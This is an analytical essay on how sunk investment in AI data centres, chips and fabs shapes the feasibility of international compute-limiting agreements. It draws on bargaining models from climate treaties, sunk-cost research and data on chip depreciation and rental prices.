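# How sunk infrastructure investments affect the feasibility of international AI agreements

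## What has been built, and what would an international limit restrict?

Researchers and campaigners have proposed international agreements to limit the most powerful AI systems, and most of the proposals work by controlling the computer hardware those systems need. Much of that hardware has already been built and paid for. Suppose diplomats ask a government that hosts a 100-megawatt (MW) data centre to sign such an agreement. A site of that size is large, though no longer big enough to train the most advanced models. *The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), values a site of this kind in the United States at roughly $10 billion over its life. Depending on its terms, the agreement might leave the site running, idle part of it or close it. Is the government less willing or less able to sign than it would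 have been before construction began?

A sunk cost is money that has been spent and cannot be recovered. A finished data centre has large sunk costs, but it can also earn revenue next year, and an army can use its chips as easily as a software company can. Future revenue and military use are separate reasons for a government to resist a limit, regardless of what the site originally cost. Few studies have examined how these factors affect AI agreements, so much of the argument must rely on older treaties and bargaining theory.

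### The assets

Chips account for most of the spending. An AI chip is a processor that performs enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research institute Epoch AI of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. This is a rough measure of the installed stock, meaning all the AI chips and data centres that exist at a given date, including chips in storage, because it gives an old chip the same weight as a new one that does several times the work. To compare chips of different capacity, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100.

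The chips are housed in buildings with heavy electrical equipment and liquid cooling, and powered by a grid connection or the owner's own turbines. The power supply often takes the longest to arrange. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American project takes about 24 months to get from approval to running chips, and one in the United Arab Emirates about 22, before any delay from war in the region. They also point out that the chips usually arrive at the end of construction. So a company whose site is a year from opening may have sunk much less than the announced price, unless it has already borrowed the rest or signed a fixed contract for delivery. If the power comes late, the chips may sit in a warehouse. They earn nothing there, but a treaty would still have to count them, since their owner could plug them in later.

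Chip factories are a separate investment from data centres and mostly have different owners. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make that memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. The countries with the most at stake in chip production do not always have the data centres. South Korea is home to two of the three memory makers, yet Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no publicly known major site running AI chips there. A limit on producing chips would therefore hurt different governments from a limit on running them.

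The hardware produces trained models, which companies use to sell services. A trained model is a very large file of numbers. It may have been very expensive to train, but copying it costs almost nothing, and satellites cannot inspect it. The revenue comes from the services. The Carnegie estimate is that, at recent prices, a 100 MW site with Nvidia's Blackwell chips takes in nearly $200 million a month once it runs at full capacity. A model still needs chips to run on, so a limit that idles chips also reduces what its owner can earn from a finished model.

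### How much there is, and where

The flow of new chips and data centres is very large relative to the existing stock. After the first-quarter results of 2026, Tom's Hardware put that year's planned capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, a figure that covers capital spending of every kind. In June, Phillips-Robins and colleagues put spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion for the biggest American technology companies and almost $1 trillion for companies and governments worldwide.

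Most of this capacity is in the United States, which hosted around 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025. The European Union hosted less than 5 per cent, which leaves roughly a fifth for China and everyone else. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world total. Individual sites show the same imbalance. By December 2025 OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on more than 200 MW. The site that Amazon and Anthropic share in New Carlisle, Indiana, appears to contain more computing power than all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined. Australia and France plan gigawatt-scale (1,000 MW) sites, but these will at best match what the industry's leaders built years earlier. *The Compute Coalition* argues for building more in democracies, so it may emphasise how far Europe lags,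 but the gap is wide enough that even substantial corrections would not close it.

China's share is harder to estimate. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its count to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million, about 5.5 per cent of the total, to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller or unidentified owners, some of which could be Chinese. The 5.5 per cent is also a share of chips, and China's share of computing power may differ.

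The United States already restricts the computing capacity China can add. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the H200, a second-tier product, and that Chinese firms were ordering few of them while they tried to develop their own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, also quotes him as saying China was "probably many years behind" in that effort. Bessent represents one side of the contest, so his judgement deserves some discount. These export controls limit China's computing capacity, but the United States imposes them without China's agreement.

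National totals also obscure the question of which country a chip should count towards under a treaty. A Chinese company can rent time on American-designed chips in a third country, and Washington has begun to act against this. According to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, the Commerce Department issued a licensing rule in November that covers advanced AI chips for data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. If a Chinese company rented a chip in Malaysia, counting by territory would use up part of Malaysia's allowance. Counting by ownership would assign the chip to the data centre's operator, and counting by use would assign it to China. Each rule would disadvantage a different set of governments.

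### Training, inference and FLOP

Training produces a model by using a vast amount of data to adjust the model's numbers. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. The same chips can generally do both, and their owner can switch them between the two as demand changes.

Researchers describe the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations in it. One operation is a FLOP. As an approximation,

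$$C = N \times p \times u \times t$$

where $C$ is the total in FLOP, $N$ is the number of chips, $p$ is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, $u$ is the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice, and $t$ is the time in seconds. Koopmanschap and Barten equate a 10 MW facility with about 10,000 H100s. An H100 has a peak speed of about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second at the precision common in training. If the chips reach 40 per cent of that for 90 days, the run comes to about $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A site with ten times as many chips could do the same run in nine days, ignoring the extra difficulty of coordinating them.

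It matters which quantity a treaty restricts, because a limit on $C$ applies to how the chips are used, while a limit on $N \times p$ applies to the chips themselves.

### Four things a limit could restrict

A **training cap** limits the computation used to train any one model. If states set it at $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the owner of the bigger site would reach the cap in nine days and could use the rest of the year for other models or for inference for paying customers. Few chips would sit idle as long as there is demand for that work. The loss falls mainly on companies that bought unusually large clusters to train bigger models than their rivals, because the cap removes most of that advantage. This loss could grow over time. If developers learn to get dangerous capabilities from less computation, states would have to lower the cap to keep its effect, and a lower cap would also restrict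 smaller sites.

A **capacity cap** limits the chips or computing power that a country or company may hold or add. The installed stock matters most for this type of limit. If the cap on holdings is below what a country already has, someone must switch off, sell or destroy working equipment. If it is at or above the present level, every existing site can keep running and the cap restricts only expansion. Two treaties with almost the same wording could therefore differ by hundreds of billions of dollars in how much the largest holder would have to give up.

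States could instead restrict **new chip production**. Chip makers and their suppliers would then lose sales, and a company with a finished building and no chips to put in it would be in trouble. Scarcity ought to raise the value of chips that companies already own, so some of those companies might quietly welcome the rule. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a one-year delay in opening costs a 100 MW American site about $543 million, or 5.5 per cent of its value. Their calculation concerns delays from slow permits and grid connections, and they call their conclusions tentative. A temporary halt in chip deliveries would have a similar effect on the owner of an unfinished site, except that competitors would have to wait as well. A permanent halt would be far worse for that owner.

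The remaining option is to restrict **particular uses**, for example by forbidding AI systems to launch military strikes on their own. Nearly all the hardware could still earn money under such a rule. But a chip used to plan strikes looks much like one used to translate documents, so other states would struggle to verify compliance.

Of the eight published proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two would cap chip production, four would require an authority's approval before a training run, and seven would create a registry of chip locations. A registry alone would not idle any chips, but owners may see it as a first step toward a cap.

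### Where diplomacy stands

No known agreement between states limits AI computing. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, U.S. President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for contact during serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.) Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He argued that a country in the lead has no reason to open its work to a rival (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Days later, he added that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American AI companies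 (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This is at most a limit on use. No written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither government had explained how it would work. Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". That probably made it easier to reach, since no company has to switch off any chips to comply.

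The formal dialogue runs separately, alongside the two countries' trade talks. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first session in September, and the governments scheduled the next for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US–China AI dialogue begins"). It is unclear whether that session took place or what it produced. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in control. Neither subject concerns the quantity of hardware. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chan also thought Trump had room to talk at all because he was confident in the American lead.

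Trump has come closer than Bessent to naming investment as an obstacle. According to Frudd (2026), in the Epoch Times article *Bessent*, he told a Fox News correspondent after the Shenzhen summit that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Most of the evidence on this subject is analogy, so it is unusual to have a head of government's own words about AI, but this was only a remark to a journalist, and it is ambiguous. He could have meant the value of existing data centres, the share prices of the companies that own them, or future profits, which a company can hope for before it has invested anything.

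## Why would money already spent change what a government will accept?

If Trump was thinking of the money that companies have already put into data centres, most economists would tell him to ignore it. A sensible decision-maker compares the future costs and benefits of each option, because money already spent is gone whichever one they choose. Heath (1995) calls deciding "on the margin" in this way one of the most basic principles of economics. A government that follows it should make the same decision about closing a data centre whether the site cost $1 billion or $10 billion to build, provided the future costs and benefits are the same.

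Yet the same government can have good reason to refuse a limit after construction that it would have accepted before.

### One data centre, before and after construction

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and, ignoring interest, will earn an operating surplus of $11 billion over its life. The operating surplus is revenue minus running costs, before subtracting the cost of construction. An international limit that forbids the data centre would be worth $5 billion to the country, perhaps because a rival would have to accept the same limit.

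If the owner drops the project before construction, it gives up 11 in surplus but saves 10 in building costs. The net loss is 1 and the limit is worth 5, so the country should accept. After construction, the 10 can't be recovered. Closing the site then loses the full 11, which is more than the limit is worth, so the country should refuse.

After construction, the building cost doesn't affect the loss from accepting the limit, which would still be 11 if the site had cost 50. Before construction, the loss is smaller by exactly the building cost, because the owner can still save that money by not building. Construction therefore changes the answer most when the building cost is most of what the asset will earn. If the site had cost only 3, dropping the plan would have meant a loss of 8, and the country would have refused the limit from the start.

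A formula covers these cases and the ones in between:

$$L = (S - F) - \max(P - F,\ 0)$$

Here $L$ is the loss from the limit, $S$ is the surplus the site would still earn without the limit, $P$ is the surplus it could still earn from uses the limit permits, and $F$ is the part of the building cost that the owner has not yet paid. The formula includes a maximum because an owner will abandon an unfinished site if the permitted uses would not cover the cost of finishing it.

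For a finished site, $F$ is zero, so the loss is $S - P$. If the site can still earn 8 from permitted uses, the loss is only 3 and the limit is acceptable again. A training cap might have this effect on a site that can sell inference instead. An owner who had known about the cap in advance would not have built the site, since 8 is less than 10, but once it exists, it makes sense to keep it running.

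The site's age has a similar effect. If the site earns 2.2 a year for five years, it has 4.4 left to earn after the third year. Closing it then would lose less than the 5 the limit is worth, so the same treaty becomes acceptable, provided the owner has not refilled the building with new chips.

Suppose the owner of a half-built site has paid 6 and has 4 left to pay. A complete ban then costs 7. Because the chips come last, the cost for a real project may stay close to its "before" figure until quite late.

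The example uses the owner's loss as a simplified measure of the country's loss. The true figure could be higher or lower than 11, because foreign shareholders may bear some of the owner's loss, and customers and armed forces may lose benefits that don't appear in the owner's accounts.

### Four mechanisms, one of them a mistake

So far, the example has measured the surplus at risk, which is the future earnings that a limit would take away. Past investment can affect a government's position in three other ways.

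Money already spent can change the disagreement point, which is what each party can expect if negotiations fail. Suppose the rival would gain 8 from the site's closure and can pay the host country to agree, and the two split the gains from any deal equally. Before any payment, the deal is worth 5 to the host and 8 to the rival, or 13 in total. Before construction, the host would make a net 1 without a deal, so the joint gain from agreeing is 12. Each side gets 6 of that, so the rival pays the host 2. After construction, the host would make 11 without a deal, so the joint gain shrinks to 2 and the payment rises to 7.

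So the parties can still reach an agreement after construction if they can pay each other, but the price will be higher. A government would be foolish to build this data centre only to raise that price, since the host spent 10 to collect an extra 5. But if the site were almost worth building anyway, a stronger position in later talks could persuade the government to build it.

Past investment also creates organised interests. A ban before construction costs the owner 1, which may be too little to fight over. After construction, the owner would lose 11, and lenders, staff and the local government also have a stake, while the benefit of 5 is spread thinly across the whole population. Under that pressure, a government might reject a limit that would leave the country slightly better off, such as closing the three-year-old site, where the benefit exceeds the loss by only 0.6.

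One reason is the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. It is the only reason that depends on the past spending itself. If one site cost five times as much as another but both had the same prospects, a government that commits the fallacy would defend the more expensive one more stubbornly.

### Do governments commit the sunk cost fallacy?

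The best-known evidence comes from *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985). In a field study, the researchers randomly assigned people buying season tickets at a college theatre to pay the full price of $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7. All the tickets covered the same plays. In the first half of the season, people who paid full price went to about 4.1 plays on average, while both discount groups went to about 3.3. The difference was no longer significant in the second half.

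In one of Arkes and Blumer's questionnaires, people imagined running an airline company that had spent $10 million developing a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90 per cent complete, a competitor started selling a better plane. Of 48 people, 41 said they would spend the remaining money to finish the project. A different group considered spending $1 million on the same unpromising plane with no earlier investment, and only 10 of 60 said they would. Arkes and Blumer explain the difference by suggesting that people do not want to appear wasteful.

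People who had already invested also rated the project as more likely to succeed, but excessive optimism is not necessary for the sunk cost effect. In *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel told half of their participants the exact probability that the project would succeed, and those participants still showed the effect. This suggests that if sunk costs do influence governments' decisions about AI, better forecasts of what data centres will earn might not remove that influence.

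Another difficulty is that a project with a lot of money in it is usually also close to completion, as the radar-proof plane was, so people may continue it because they like to finish things. Boehne and Paese (2000) examined this explanation. The distinction matters for a treaty because a government that wants to finish what it started would protect sites under construction, whereas one that doesn't want to waste money would protect completed sites as well. The theatre study is closer to the case of completed sites, since the customers had already bought their tickets and only had to decide whether to use them.

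These subjects were theatre customers and people answering questionnaires, and governments differ from them in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. Officials have staff who are paid to analyse decisions, and *Sunk cost fallacy*, a reference entry, cites research by Ronayne and colleagues (2021) in which people with a greater capacity for cognitive reflection tended to show less of this behaviour. But politicians have more reason than theatre-goers to worry about looking wasteful. Arkes and Blumer quote a supporter of the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a large American canal project, who argued that stopping at a late stage would waste the money already invested. The argument evidently seemed respectable enough to make in public, though it may have been cover for local interests that wanted the canal.

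If governments commit the sunk cost fallacy because they don't want to look wasteful, it should be strongest where the government paid for the assets itself and the leaders who approved them are still in office. That fits a state-funded computing project better than most American data centres, which private companies have paid for. An American president could therefore sign an agreement limiting AI without admitting to having wasted public money. A leader who would lose office by admitting a mistake has a sound personal reason to continue, so continuing is not a fallacy for that leader, even if the country suffers.

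The sunk cost fallacy is hard to detect in a government's behaviour, because the surplus at risk would explain a refusal to close a profitable data centre even without it. Better evidence would be a government that refused to close sites with little left to earn and no military use, or that defended whichever of two equally profitable sites had cost more to build. Until someone finds such a case, the fallacy is a possible additional reason for resistance to AI limits, and an explanation that relies on it alone is weak.

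### Building with a negotiation in view

Governments may also choose what to build knowing that they will negotiate later. Economists have studied this problem in climate policy. The most detailed analysis of the bargaining is *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole, 2010), written after the 2009 Copenhagen conference put off binding emission cuts.

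The model has two regions and two periods. In the first period, each region chooses how clean its equipment will be without consulting the other. In the second, they bargain over emissions and can pay each other. A region with dirtier equipment benefits more from each extra unit of emissions, much as permission to burn coal is worth more to the owner of a coal plant than to the owner of a wind farm. If the talks fail, each region pollutes until one more unit would do it more harm than good. If they succeed, the regions pollute less because they count the harm to both.

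In simplified notation, region $i$ ends up with

$$V_i = U_i + D_i + \alpha_i\,(J - D_i - D_j)$$

where $U_i$ is its first-period payoff, $D_i$ and $D_j$ are what the two regions would get in the second period if talks failed, $J$ is what they get jointly from an agreement, and $\alpha_i$ is region $i$'s bargaining power, the share of the gain it can claim. The same expression can be rearranged as

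$$V_i = U_i + (1 - \alpha_i)\,D_i + \alpha_i\,(J - D_j)$$

which makes the incentives easier to see. A region benefits when its own disagreement payoff goes up and when the other region's goes down. A weak bargainer cares mostly about the former and a strong one mostly about the latter.

Beccherle and Tirole (2011) derive three effects from this. One is **effort substitution** (called "effort rebalancing" in the working paper), which concerns a region's own disagreement payoff, meaning what it gets if talks fail. Without an agreement, the region will pollute more, so its dirty equipment will be worth more. A region with little bargaining power gets little beyond its disagreement payoff, so it prepares for failure and puts less effort into cleaning up before the talks.

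**Brinkmanship** changes what the other side will accept. Dirty equipment makes it credible that a region will pollute heavily if there is no deal. That pollution would hurt the other region, so it will give up more to get a deal. The effect is larger when the region making the threat has a lot of bargaining power and when its neighbour is very sensitive to pollution.

If harm grows faster than pollution, one region's commitment to pollute heavily makes each further unit of pollution more damaging than it would otherwise be. This gives the other region a reason to cut its own emissions even without an agreement, which benefits the polluter. Weak bargainers gain the most because they depend most on what happens if talks fail.

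One of Beccherle and Tirole's applications, to investment in green technology, is simple enough to work through with illustrative numbers. Let each region suffer harm of 0.4 per unit of pollution and have equal bargaining power. Cleaning up a share $X$ of industry in the first period costs $X^2/2$, and cleaning up a share $Y$ of whatever is still dirty in the second period costs $Y^2/2$ for each unit of dirty industry. The results are:

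| When the regions negotiate | Share of industry made clean in the first period | Second-period emissions per region |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 48% | 0.104 |
| Only in the second period | 28% | 0.144 |
| Never | 32% | 0.408 |

In this example, waiting to negotiate reduces early clean-up by 20 percentage points, 8 from effort substitution and 12 from brinkmanship. The rival's-cost effect is absent because harm rises in a straight line. Emissions after a late agreement are about 38 per cent higher than after an early one, but only about a third of what they would be with no agreement, so a late deal is still well worth having here. However, Beccherle and Tirole show that for some cost functions, when early clean-up is cheap, emissions after a late deal can be higher than if the regions had never expected to negotiate.

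In every version of their model, delaying an agreement leads to dirtier equipment than agreeing immediately. But if the two regions are alike and their payoffs take a simple quadratic form, expecting later talks has the same effect as never negotiating, because the incentives offset each other.

Small countries also engage in brinkmanship. They have little bargaining power, but nearly all the harm from their pollution falls on others, so their threats remain effective. Beccherle and Tirole also mention a domestic version, in which a government must later bargain with an industrial lobby strengthened by the pollution permits it received earlier.

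The talks do not break down in any of these versions. The regions know each other's payoffs and can pay each other, so they always find the deal that maximises their joint benefit. Past investment makes that deal weaker, or changes who pays. The model therefore does not support the claim that AI data centres will make a treaty impossible.

A related strategy is to make restraint more expensive on purpose. In *Global environmental problems and the strategic choice of technology*, a 1992 working paper that became a 1994 article with Wolfgang Buchholz, Konrad considered countries that could adopt a cheaper method of reducing emissions at no extra cost. Some may refuse it because the expensive method lets them credibly say that they will not cut much. Other countries then cut more, and the outcome if later negotiations fail is more favourable to the countries that refused. Similarly, a government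 might let hospitals, banks and weapons laboratories share the same AI computing clusters so that switching off any part would be disruptive. It might also do this for convenience, so the arrangement alone would not prove a strategic motive.

### Hold-up, and why data centres are not windmills

A country that expects to negotiate may also invest too little. Economists call this hold-up. One party makes an investment it cannot take back, and others use that to claim a larger share of the gains. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, gives the example of renewable energy. A country that has built many windmills can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others ask it to make the biggest cuts, and countries that expect this build fewer windmills.

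In Harstad's model, a country's energy consumption equals its emissions plus its renewable capacity. The countries are otherwise identical, and the agreement they negotiate gives them all the same energy consumption, regardless of how much renewable capacity each has built. If one country adds a unit of capacity, its emission allowance therefore falls by one unit relative to the others', and part of the benefit of its investment goes to them.

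Countries also have less reason to invest in a solution of their own if they expect an agreement to reduce climate damage anyway. Investment before a short-term agreement can then fall below the level countries would choose if they never expected to negotiate. Every country can end up worse off than with no agreement, particularly if there are many countries and the technology is costly and long-lasting. They will still sign, because by the time they negotiate they have already made their investment decisions, and each gains from lower emissions.

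The problem returns whenever an agreement is about to expire. *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements* (Eichner and Schopf, 2020) models countries' investment in green energy. In the model, ten countries that take full account of the harm to one another would each invest ten times as much as a country acting alone. In the last period of the agreement, their investment falls to the level of a country outside it. *Climate Contracts* (Harstad, 2012) also finds that countries invest too little under short contracts and near the end of longer ones.

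Harstad considers the underinvestment result robust because it appears in models with quite different assumptions, but the support for it is still mostly theoretical. He counts only two global climate agreements, Kyoto and Paris, and his direct evidence is limited to a 2008 newspaper report in which leaders seeking concessions said countries like Denmark had an advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy.

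A windmill makes it easier to comply with an emissions limit, but a data centre makes it harder to comply with a limit on computing. This argument therefore does not show that the prospect of an AI treaty leads governments to build fewer data centres. Data centres are closer to what Harstad calls "brown technology", such as drilling equipment, which makes pollution more attractive. He concludes that an agreement without an outside enforcer may have to limit investment in brown technology directly, because countries that own a lot of it are more tempted to cheat. The AI counterparts of windmills would be tools that make restraint easier, such as chips whose past use can be verified, and hold-up gives states a reason to underinvest in those tools.

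Private owners of data centres also face a kind of hold-up, because a treaty could limit a site after they have paid to build it. In the earlier example, a site costs 10 to build and earns 11. If the owner thinks a treaty might close it without compensation on the day it opens, building is worthwhile only if the chance of closure is below one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. If the site could still earn 8 from permitted uses, the owner could tolerate a chance of up to one in three. A credible threat of an uncompensated limit should therefore discourage building. Companies are nevertheless spending heavily. They may consider strict limits unlikely, expect exemptions or compensation, or hope for much larger margins than in the example, but the spending alone does not show which explanation is right.

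### Which assumptions fit AI?

The timing fits these models, since companies are building before any binding limit exists. But the strategic effects in the models depend on governments expecting a real negotiation over limits, and the current American position gives little sign that Washington expects one. A government that does not expect to negotiate will not build data centres to strengthen its bargaining position. If serious talks began later, its data centres would still change the disagreement point (what each side gets without a deal), even though they were built for profit or security.

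In Beccherle and Tirole's model the government also chooses the investment, but in the American AI industry companies do. Beccherle and Tirole faced the same objection for green technology and replied that governments have considerable influence over private investment through taxes and subsidies. That reply partly applies to AI, since governments also control permits, export licences and access to the grid. It applies better to a state that directs its companies closely than to one that mostly lets them build what they like.

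Payments between the parties are a bigger problem. In the worked example, a payment of 7 made closing a finished site possible. The United States and China seem very unlikely to accept cash to switch off data centres, though concessions on trade or chip exports might work similarly. If the parties cannot find a substitute, the host compares 5 with 11 and refuses. Past investment could then block an agreement altogether, a worse outcome than any in the climate models.

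The hold-up models may also be too pessimistic because of what they assume can be verified. Harstad (2010), in *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Games*, assumes that countries can write emission levels into a contract but not investments, because investments are hard to check. The reverse may be true for AI, since a large data centre is easier to see than the work its chips are doing, so a treaty could restrict the investment itself. If states could verify and limit both the investment and how the chips are used, they could write a complete contract, which in Harstad's framework lets identical countries reach the best joint outcome.

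The assumption about harm may fit AI worst. Climate damage depends on total emissions, and no country wants more of it. Some AI risks are similar. An accident with a very capable system could hurt everyone, so a state that sees its rival building fast might slow down to avoid adding to the danger. But states also want AI for military and economic advantage, and a state that fears falling behind is likely to answer its rival's new data centres with more of its own. If it does, raising the rival's cost fails as a strategy, and both sides end up with a larger surplus at risk.

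Whether this makes countries less willing to agree depends on how it changes the gain from an agreement, which is $J - D_i - D_j$ in the formula. Profitable sites increase what a country can expect without a deal, which shrinks the gain. But if the same sites make an unrestrained race more frightening, they reduce what both countries can expect without a deal, and the gain grows. The climate models don't show which effect is larger for AI.

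Finally, the models' results hold only if equipment from the first period still matters in the second. Harstad finds that underinvestment does more harm when more of the technology survives into the next round of talks. A power station or a wind farm can easily last through a decade of negotiations. The data centre in the worked example has a five-year life, so closing it would cost nothing if negotiators took five years to reach an agreement.

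## How long do AI assets last, and does new hardware soon outgrow them?

The big technology companies assume that their AI servers will last about five years, but almost everything else a data centre depends on lasts much longer.

### From chips to power stations

The table compares the main assets. The lifespans given for servers and buildings come from company accounts, while "decades" is the usual expectation for heavy infrastructure. Most of the construction times are estimates by Epoch AI.

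| Asset | How long it stays useful | Time to buy or build |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips and servers | 5 to 6 years in most accounts; 2 to 3 according to a prominent critic | About half a year for tens of thousands of chips |
| Data-centre building | About 20 years | 1 to 2 years |
| Power plant | Decades | 2 to 3 years |
| Grid connection | Decades | Varies, and often the longest wait |
| Advanced chip factory | Decades for the building, less for its most advanced machines | 4 to 5 years |
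| Trained model | Does not wear out | Weeks or months of computing |

AI assets mostly lose their value faster than railways did, although people often compare the two booms. Steel mills and rail tracks lost their value over 40 to 45 years, according to Brightman, a critic of AI spending quoted in Fortune (2026). Most of the money in a data centre goes into chips that last a fraction of that time.

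The longest-lasting assets also tend to have the most uses outside AI. A power station built for a data centre can supply a town. TSMC makes chips for smartphones as well as for AI, and the three big memory makers also supply cars and games consoles. A limit on AI chips would cut these firms' profits, but they could still sell their other chips, so their surplus from permitted uses in the earlier formula is high. AI chips have fewer uses outside AI, but they lose value quickly.

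A building that lasts 20 years creates some lock-in, because its owner expects to replace the chips in it several times. Take the site that cost 10 to build and earned 11, and suppose 7 of the 10 went on chips. When those chips wear out, the owner must spend another 7 to earn another 11. A ban at that point would cost 4, which is less than the 5 the limit is worth to the country, so the country should accept it. Before the site was built, the same ban would have cost only 1. It costs 3 more now because the owner has already spent 3 on the building and its power supply and doesn't need to spend it again for the second round of chips.

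### Two years or six?

Companies depreciate equipment, spreading its cost over the years they expect to use it, so assuming a longer life raises the profits they report now. Servers that cost $600 million reduce reported profit by $150 million a year if depreciated over four years, or by $100 million a year over six.

Most of the large cloud companies have chosen to depreciate their equipment over more years. Accounting Today reported that Microsoft went from four years to six in 2022, and Oracle from four to five in 2023. Meta now uses five and a half years, a change that reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.9 billion, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *AI's Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess* (2026). Amazon instead cut the life of some of its equipment from six years to five at the start of 2025, which it expected to reduce operating income by about $700 million. Its stated reason,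 quoted in Clapham's *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (2025), was the "increased pace of technology development".

Michael Burry, an investor who predicted the American housing collapse of 2008, thinks the chips' real useful life is two to three years. He estimates that the big technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because that is how long they have seen them last, according to The National Law Review. Nvidia has an interest in the answer, but the research firm Alpine Macro also thought the fears were overstated, as Fortune (2025) reported, partly because better software had made the five-year-old A100 chip two to three times faster than when it was new.

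The two sides may be measuring different things, because a chip can stop being good enough to train the most advanced models long before it stops being useful. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it at 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. After that, the chip can still run finished models. A company that buys the chip a year after its release gets a year less of frontier training from it.

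These accounting choices don't change what a treaty would cost, because the loss from closing a site is the operating surplus its chips would have earned. After three years, a six-year depreciation schedule leaves half the purchase price on the books and a four-year schedule leaves a quarter, even though the machines are identical.

### What customers pay for old chips

Rental prices are a better guide to that surplus. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the average rent of an H100 at $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.79 in July 2025. The rent then hardly changed, and was $2.80 in March 2026. Over the whole period, it fell by roughly 30 per cent a year.

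This is close to what the progress of newer chips would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. An old chip whose rent fell just enough to match would lose about a third of its value every year.

A decline like that puts most of a chip's earnings in its first years, which changes the worked example. The site there earned a surplus of 2.2 a year for five years, so it had 4.4 left to earn after three. If the surplus instead shrinks by a third each year but still totals 11 over five years, about 4 is left after two years and 2.1 after three. A treaty worth 5 to the owner therefore becomes acceptable after two years instead of three, as long as the owner has not bought new chips.

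SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that no chips of any type were available on demand. The technology site Digital Citizen reports stronger prices even for the A100, which dates from 2020. An H100 rented continuously at $2.35 an hour brings in more than $20,000 a year. The chip cost about $30,000 in 2023, not counting the server and the building. Some H100s were already three years old, so Burry's estimate of two to three years looks too short for this generation. But these prices come from a shortage and could change quickly if demand slumps.

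Old chips also cost little to run compared with what they earn. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about 14 cents an hour. If the rent started at $2.35 an hour and fell by a third each year, it would take seven years to fall to the cost of electricity. Staff and repair costs would shorten that time, but owners still have reason to keep a chip running long after they have written it off.

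A shortage of power can lead owners to replace chips sooner. The energy efficiency of leading chips improves by about 40 per cent each year, so an owner who cannot get a bigger grid connection may remove working chips to free up power for newer ones. The old chips could then go to a site with spare power, perhaps in another country. A treaty that counted only the chips at the first site would miss them.

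### How quickly new capacity dwarfs the old

If total computing capacity multiplies by $g$ every year and nobody retires any chips, today's stock makes up a share

$$\text{share after } t \text{ years} = g^{-t}$$

of the total $t$ years from now. Two older estimates by Epoch AI are often used for $g$. One is 2.3 for Nvidia's chips since 2019, which leaves today's stock with 19 per cent of the total after two years. The other is 3.3 for all the major designers since 2022, which leaves it with 9 per cent.

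The latest figure falls between them. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put computing capacity at 2.6 times its level a year earlier. At that rate, today's stock would make up 15 per cent of the total after two years. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Growth of 2.6 times a year would bring the total to about 135 million by the end of 2027.

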